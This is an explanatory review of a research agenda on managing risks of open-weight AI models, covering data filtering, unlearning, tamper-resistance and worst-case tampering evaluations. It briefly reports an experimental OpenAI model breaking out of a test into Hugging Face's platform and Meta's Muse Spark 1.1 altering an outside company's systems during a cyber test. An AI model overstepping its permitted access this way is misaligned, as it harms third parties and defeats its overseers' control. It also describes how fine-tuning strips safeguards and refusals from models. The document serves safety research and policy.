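# Open Technical Problems in Managing the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models

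## What does the paper propose, and where does it stand in the debate over open weights?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, is a research agenda that lists 16 unsolved problems in making AI models safer when anyone can download and change them.

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. A developer sets them in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of data and gains most of its core knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, which includes teaching it to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, and anyone who has the weights can do it. The researchers use "tampering" to mean changing the weights, or the model's internal activity as it runs,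 in a way that can undo its safeguards.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that "open source" properly means releasing the training data and code as well. Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi have open weights. Anthropic's Claude is closed-weight, so users can reach it only through an interface (an API) that the company controls.

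*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) has 22 authors. They come from universities including MIT, Stanford, Princeton and Oxford, from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced models), from Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open models) and from safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. None lists a company that trains frontier models (the most capable of their time). FAR.AI dates the paper to 1 October 2025. Casper and colleagues published the reviewed version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. The paper went up on the preprint server arXiv that August, but it still describes the field as it was in 2025.

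### Why open weights are hard to manage

Casper and colleagues give six reasons, and the simplest concerns filters. Developers of closed models commonly run separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. A developer can ship the same filters with an open model, but whoever runs the model can leave them off.

Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove, but further training can strip them out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training this way by accident, and adds that standard evaluations often miss the damage. People also remove safeguards on purpose. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them, and describe modified open image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual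 abuse material. They concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make removal very laborious.

Release is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the authors wrote. OpenAI could have taken down the official copy, but nothing reliably stops existing copies from running or spreading. (The pairing is an illustration. The authors report no comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b.)

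The other three difficulties also arise because the developer loses contact with the model. A company that runs an API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules, but it can't do any of this for a copy on a private machine. Open models also tend to pass between many parties, often in several countries. Any of them can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger, and it is then hard to establish who is responsible. Finally, researchers struggle to find out where a model has spread and what people do with it, which makes it hard to collect the evidence that would settle the argument over open release.

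### The scope test and the 16 problems

The paper covers only safety measures that use methods from machine-learning research, apply to open releases, and cannot be trivially disabled by users. It excludes output filters because users can trivially disable them. It also excludes ordinary safety fine-tuning, tests based only on a model's inputs and outputs, and marks that identify AI-made content, because none of these has distinct implications for open models. Nontechnical measures are also outside its scope, including usage policies, customer checks, incident reporting, withdrawing a faulty model, and governance generally.

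What remains is 16 problems, which the authors sort by the stage of a model's life.

- Training data curation: (1) how the effect of filtering differs between kinds of harm; (2) how to scale filtering across languages, media, datasets and model sizes; (3) how the contents of training data give rise to abilities.
- Tamper-resistant training: (4) how to make unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, survive tampering; (5) how to edit a model's beliefs with few side effects; (6) whether a model can resist retrieving harmful information it never learned.
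- Tampering evaluation: (7) how to build rigorous benchmarks; (8) which modifications to use for a worst-case estimate; (9) how to identify effective attacks and defences systematically; (10) how to evaluate thousands of models.
- Staged deployment: (11) how easily attackers could steal or rebuild the part of a model that a developer keeps on its own servers; (12) how to make such split models cheaper and more competitive; (13) whether hardware locking (tying a model to particular secure chips) or homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data) is practical.
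- Model provenance: (14) how to put an identifying watermark in a model that survives common modifications; (15) how to infer models' ancestry at scale; (16) whether proof of training, a cryptographic record of how a developer trained a model, is practical.

The boundary is less clear than it looks. A split or encrypted model is not an open release, and the paper includes these techniques only as steps toward one. The boundary also depends heavily on what "trivially" means. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reported that existing tamper-resistant fine-tuning could be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. That is not much harder than switching off a filter, so these methods belong on the list mainly because they might improve.

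Casper and colleagues do not rank the problems they list. The institute named two priorities, based on the best guesses of its own safeguards researchers. These were data curation, to reduce the risk of a release, and full-access audits, to measure that risk before anyone decides to release. In a full-access audit, testers work with the model's weights and can fine-tune it as an attacker would. The choice of data curation draws on a study that the institute ran with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, in which filtering the training data could resist adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. Four of the paper's authors work at the institute, so the emphasis on data curation in both documents should not count as two independent judgements.

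The institute's overview also covers filters, which still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and the option of keeping a high-risk model closed. The paper's scope test excludes both, so its 16 problems are not a complete safety plan. The authors also warn that technical measures may not be the most important ones.

### How far behind open models are

How urgent this is depends on how soon open models gain worrying abilities. Casper and colleagues put the lag behind closed models at 6 to 12 months, citing work from 2024 and 2025. For general ability, that figure is now too high, and it probably was when the paper first appeared. The research group Epoch AI reports an average lag of around three months in October 2025 on its *Open-weight models* page. For the first months of 2026, it found an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, about the gap between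 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening.

The newest measurement is from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The figures also leave out any models that closed developers had built but not yet released.

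Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older. On long simulated attacks it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though the institute treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it used few simulations. In October 2026 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. The two studies used different tests, so they can't be used to tell whether the gap has grown since July, but they suggest the lower end of the paper's range still roughly fits cybersecurity.

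A half-year lag gives defenders a short time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before comparable abilities become available without safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### The argument over release

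Few people in this debate deny that open weights have large benefits. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Organisations can run an open model privately, without sending data to its maker, and no provider can change or retire the version they depend on. Open models also tend to be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute paid roughly $85 for one long simulated attack with a leading Claude model, and estimated that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though attackers benefit from these lower prices too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which is openly a work of advocacy, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

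Safeguards on closed models can hinder defence. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, also worries about leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies.

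The dispute is mostly about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine, or from a closed model with its safeguards bypassed, blocking the release adds little safety and gives up its benefits. Casper and colleagues, citing Kapoor and colleagues (2024), say it is unclear how much risk open models pose compared with closed ones.

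The marginal-risk principle is reasonable but hard to apply. Every open release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases could each add very little risk while the total climbs. People also cite evidence that doesn't measure marginal risk. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) retells a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked an open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which is alarming, but marginal risk depends on whether the instructions would work and whether the person could have found them anyway, and the anecdote doesn't establish either. Tests of tampered models would be better evidence, but developers of open models almost never reported them in 2025.

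The paper takes no side on the size of the added risk. Casper and colleagues expect a good future to involve a balance of open and closed models. They write that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were released, even with safeguards. Others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed, and still others might be dangerous either way. They want safeguards partly because a serious incident could cause a backlash against open models in general, a concern that supporters of openness can share.

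Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered approach that decides case by case. A developer would open a model only given credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, and would otherwise restrict access. They do not accept the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, and they observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to open. Their approach seems a sensible way to frame the decision, but it depends on a test that can show when a model is safe enough, and for open weights that test must also cover modified versions. Problems 7 to 10 on the paper's list are about building such a test.

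MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants equal duties for open and closed developers. His best example is Meta, which disclosed in August 2026 that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached and altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing the closed model but exempting the open one. The usual objection is that checking guardrails is pointless if anyone can remove them. He replies that people can also strip safety features from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation (training another model on their outputs). This is only partly convincing, because a closed developer can watch for such attempts and cut off the account. The stronger argument is that ordinary use also carries risks, and most users never remove the guardrails.

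His proposal also needs a way to ban models that fail. He would enforce a ban through the platforms that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. This would probably deter ordinary businesses from using banned models, but it would do little about private copies or hosts abroad. He would rely on cooperation with China to deal with the hosts abroad. Stoica doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

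Export controls face the same difficulty. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), sees the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. Closed models like these are also easier to restrict than open-weight ones, because a single company controls access to them.

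Once weights are public, no one can switch the model off, and Khawam expects controls to work only "at the right chokepoints". An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to vet their users, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight work would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That outcome may benefit China commercially. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, where the profit came from selling everything around what was given away.

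### Where policy stands

US policy has moved towards reviewing closed models and leaving open ones alone. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). By August, the plan for these voluntary reviews exempted open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open models and decided against it. A further order and an accord with industry followed on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, presents them as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later, the review framework was still unpublished, and Conner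 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

Özcan and colleagues describe the EU's and China's rules as of July 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice advised developers of all general-purpose models, open or closed, to adopt core safety measures before release. Because open models are difficult to monitor after release, it emphasized documentation and pre-release safeguards. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also applied to both open and closed models, but dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Chinese developers have since embraced openness with some success. Hall reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight.

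## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of a model that anyone can retrain?

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train on everything and try to suppress the dangerous knowledge later. Leaving it out has worked much better so far. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to remove knowledge once a model has learned it. But no method tested so far stops a person with suitable data and a modest budget from teaching the model that knowledge.

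### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. The UK AI Security Institute's preference for data curation is based on this study, whose two lead authors also lead the research agenda. The researchers used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test whose questions relate to biological threats but are not hazardous themselves.

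Their filter has two stages. The first is a text search that checks every training document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model compiled from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics. This search takes very little computing power. Any document with at least two of the terms goes on to the second stage, a classifier, which is a small model that judges whether the document is about the unwanted topics. The list alone catches about 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of what it flags is harmless, and the classifier identifies those harmless documents so they can stay in the training data. Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model.

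The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The "strong" filter discarded every document the list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, by always picking the longest answer, while blind guessing gives 25%. So the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35%. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them, filtering cut the score from 36% to 24%, about chance. Filtering lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by only half a percentage point.

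They then fine-tuned the models twice through a set of 24,453 papers about the unwanted topics, which took about 10,000 training steps (weight updates, each from one batch of examples) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Well-meaning users can also weaken defences by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the added defences but left the filtered models' scores on the unwanted topics unchanged.

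The experiment was limited to small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. A multiple-choice score measures recall of facts, which is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone carry out a difficult project. The 10,000-step figure is only the length of the longest attack they ran, and they expect other forms of tampering to work better.

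### What it costs to overcome

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with what other defences withstand, but it is cheap. The fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, which comes to $170 at an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour. A single run may have cost less. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) interprets the 17 hours as covering all four runs, which would put each at roughly 10 GPU-hours, or $50. By comparison, the computing contract for pretraining the models was worth $476,000.

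So computing power isn't a real barrier. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good data may be the bottleneck instead. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, which suggests an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble something similar. Truly hazardous material should be even harder to collect.

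This is plausible, but nobody has shown how good the data has to be. The $200,000 also paid for test questions and cybersecurity material. Once somebody has built a dataset, others can copy it for free.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data gives little protection when that material is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, with up to 3 billion weights and no viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins and hardly affected their other predictions, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80. That figure excludes the cost of finding the sequences, because most are in public databases. The team concluded that protecting such models may require controlling access to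 the data or to the models themselves. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose preferred technique is filtering.

### Which abilities filtering can remove

The first problem the agenda lists is that filtering works for some kinds of harm and not others. It seems to work best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It does much worse with tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their hypothesis, which fits the results so far, is that a model needs no particular facts to be abusive, so removing examples of abuse doesn't make it incapable of abuse.

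Even for technical knowledge, how well filtering works depends heavily on how the developer builds the filter. OpenAI reported that filtering had little effect in its gpt-oss study. Casper and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why results differ between studies.

Hacking is a harder case, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on models with up to 5 billion weights, covering subjects including cybersecurity, virology and nuclear physics. Leaving cybersecurity papers out of the training data made a model worse at predicting text in that field and had little effect elsewhere. This shows that a developer can remove the subject as a whole, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep the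 defensive knowledge.

A filter may also miss abilities that arise from harmless-looking data. Language models can piece together general knowledge from scattered information, and Casper and colleagues say there is still no practical theory for predicting which data produces which abilities. An early example is OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned some basic French from stray phrases in otherwise English documents.

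The protein study shows that filtering training data can remove one ability quite cleanly but leave a related one that can be partly recovered with permitted data. The models relied on data from the particular viral family to predict viral sequences and did not readily generalize from other families. But when the largest filtered model was fine-tuned on non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations.

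### Finer filters and larger models

The GPT-2 example suggests filtering smaller pieces of text. A document about gardening may contain one medical sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. In the stronger of their two methods, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and trained the model to predict only the remaining text.

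The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

After refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. This counts against some researchers' worry that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model simply learned to tell familiar material from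 unfamiliar. If so, it would be of little use to a developer who wanted different rules for different branches of medicine, and the filtered models did struggle to tell such branches apart.

The 7,000-fold figure describes how much the model failed to learn, but its resistance to fine-tuning was much weaker. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted topics. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

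Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering removes more of the unwanted ability from larger models. This eases one concern in the agenda, that bigger models might learn more from whatever slips through the filter. It is less clear whether filtering is also harder to undo in larger models. Undoing it took more retraining in the larger protein models, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that the amount of medical text needed to undo document filtering stayed about the same, or fell slightly, as language models grew from 113 million to 1 billion weights. All of these models are much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights.

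There is less evidence on other media and languages. *Pristine Models* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with image generators, isolating unwanted concepts during pretraining cut accuracy on them to 0% and preserved useful concepts better than the strongest of the methods that remove concepts after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* used an English-language web corpus, and its keyword list would need rebuilding for other languages. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long, expensive training run.

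### Suppressing knowledge after training

Filtering can't help with a model that already exists, so developers need unlearning for that. One of the strongest methods is circuit breaking. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which later layers use. Circuit breaking trains small add-on weights to keep these numbers the same on harmless text, but to turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful text, so that later layers lose the information they carried. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version of the *Deep Ignorance* test, but fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly undid its effect.

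Another approach trains the model against simulated tampering. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes it as a min-max problem. An inner loop searches for the limited change to the weights that would restore the most unwanted knowledge. An outer loop adjusts the weights so that the model would still lack that knowledge after the change, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The method can only prepare a model for the attacks that the developer simulates, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have so far trained against only a narrow range. O'Brien and colleagues excluded TAR, a well-known version of the method, from their comparison because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

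Defences against retraining do much worse in other teams' tests than in their inventors' reports. In 2025 Casper and colleagues wrote that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas the best defence in other teams' tests withstood several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But many methods failed within dozens of steps, and those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge.

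Suppressed knowledge comes back easily because most of it is still in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test for this. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and then ask about the rest. If the model can also recall the rest, it must have kept them, because the retraining didn't include them. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that leading unlearning methods allowed more than 88% of the knowledge to be recovered.

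Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, give a mathematical reason why this kind of defence fails. Fine-tuning moves the weights along a gradient, the direction that most quickly improves the model on the new data. For a small enough step, the gain in a forbidden ability is at most about

η × L × ‖g‖

where η is the size of the step, L measures how sensitive the ability is to changes in the weights, and ‖g‖ is the length of the part of the gradient that affects the ability. Ordinary unlearning lowers the model's current score and does nothing in particular about g. Two models can therefore look equally ignorant on the day of release and learn at very different speeds afterwards.

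They propose shrinking g before release, even for knowledge the model has never had, and call this preemptive unlearning. They briefly fine-tune a throwaway copy on a sample of forbidden material and record which internal units become more active. They then push those units in the original model into a range where changes in their input barely alter their output, so little of the gradient passes through. The training also suppresses forbidden answers and preserves normal ones.

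The results are mixed. In one test, an attacker tried to teach models facts about 20 fictional authors, using different facts from those the defender had trained on. On a small Llama model, the attacker reached an extraction score of at most 28% while keeping the model useful, compared with 50% with no defence and 31% with the best rival method. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker reached 98.4%, against 98.5% with no defence. The method looked better on WMDP-Bio, where it held accuracy to 34%, compared with 65% for the undefended model. But RMU, which has collapsed quickly elsewhere, held accuracy to 35%, so the attack, which lasted only 150 steps, was probably too gentle to tell a durable defence from a weak one.

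### Building resistance into pretraining

Casper and colleagues suggested that tamper-resistance methods might work better if developers used them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tried this with medical knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training data with the most medical content, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make it match an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. In their smallest model, the attacker needed only three times as many as after filtering alone, so the advantage may keep growing with model size.

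Still, 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. The figure for filtering alone was 0.10 million, far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, which it might do partly by learning their style. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat any single number as the strength of a defence.

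A developer can instead have the model learn the material in a part that can later be deleted. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a model and arranged its training so that text on each sensitive subject mainly updated one module. Deleting a module gave nearly the same result as filtering, and the model then resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens roughly as well as a filtered one. When only part of the sensitive data was labelled, deletion removed the ability far better than filtering did. With a single training run, a developer could publish a model without its virology module and offer the full version to vetted laboratories. The team expects a larger fine-tuning attack to restore some of the ability, as it would for a filtered model.

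*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design and tests it on the text of the Harry Potter books. After the text was removed, the model relearned it about as slowly as a model that had never seen it, while fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within 10 steps.

### False beliefs and retrieved information

A developer could also teach a model false information, so that a person who extracts its knowledge gets useless instructions. The developer can either edit particular weights or fine-tune the model on text that presents the false claims as true. Casper and colleagues say that it is hard with either method to make a belief hold across different situations, and that changing one belief can disturb others.

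O'Brien and colleagues tried training models on false information at scale, but it didn't work. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the unwanted topics in two ways, one with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The models became slightly slower to learn the real material, but their scores on the unwanted topics often went up. The researchers suspect that seeing so much biology-related text helped the models guess well on the test. They had also altered each document separately, so the errors were probably not consistent with each other. Anthropic had earlier reported success with a similar method on a smaller scale, so a more careful version might work.

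Retrieval is a more basic difficulty, because a model can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of harmful text wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks data filtering among the most durable defences, and recommends several layers of protection partly because of retrieval.

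This matters less where a person could easily find the information without the model, because the marginal risk is low. The greater concern is a model that can find, select and combine specialist material that a layperson could not. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks the background knowledge might also be worse at research, and filtering would then still offer some protection. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models when they wrote the agenda.

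## How can a model be tested when anyone can change it?

Developers usually test a model in the form they plan to release. For an open model, this gives only a lower bound on what users could get it to do. A model that shows no dangerous ability in the test may lack the ability or may just refuse to use it, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

Modifying a model can greatly change its test results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the team had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

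Tampering evaluations measure what a model can do after testers have modified it. Casper and colleagues warn that without such tests, developers may miss serious risks and may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that only look good in an evaluation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls worst-case testing a necessary step for open releases. Even these tests can underestimate the danger, because a more skilled attacker might get further than the testers did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

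### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran its test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost nothing without harming its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to research questions on the web and solve specialist problems, with extra practice at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it lagged furthest behind experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

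The team compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, often by a small margin, but fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model.

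The cybersecurity training hardly helped. Any gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Open models have improved a lot since then, as Epoch AI's Firefox attacks show.

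OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the results informed the release. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model stayed below OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

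The second conclusion depended on timing. SecureBio had found the modified gpt-oss generally stronger than the DeepSeek model, the best open model available to it at the time. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Their release lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to weigh absolute risk as well.

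OpenAI's comparison probably overstated the lead of gpt-oss over other open models, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models. It may also have underestimated the absolute risk of gpt-oss, because the training sets were small and the software tools given to the model were simple. The independent evaluator METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It declined to use stronger tools in every test because it expected little further gain.

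The team also reported a result on data filtering that seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related datasets, but had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When the team trained both models to comply, they did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains. But gpt-oss still had about half as much biology data as o4-mini, and a model might learn a subject well from that much. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of the material. The OpenAI team also suggests that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on the missing data, but it did not test this.

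### What other developers have published

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded families of open language models from 2025 and for several image and video generators. Only OpenAI's covered tampering tests, and the researchers knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Other companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

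At least one developer, Thinking Machines, has since followed OpenAI. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes its study of Inkling, an open model with 975 billion weights released in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company fine-tuned copies of both to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models offer. It published this conclusion without scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the comparison was. The test also appears to have been milder than OpenAI's. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) presents the copies as a way to estimate abilities that the safeguards hide, and neither document mentions extra training to increase those abilities.

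Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) excludes malicious fine-tuning from its evaluation of an open coding model with 32 billion weights. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it planned to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations. The assumption is weak, because one expert can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for others to use.

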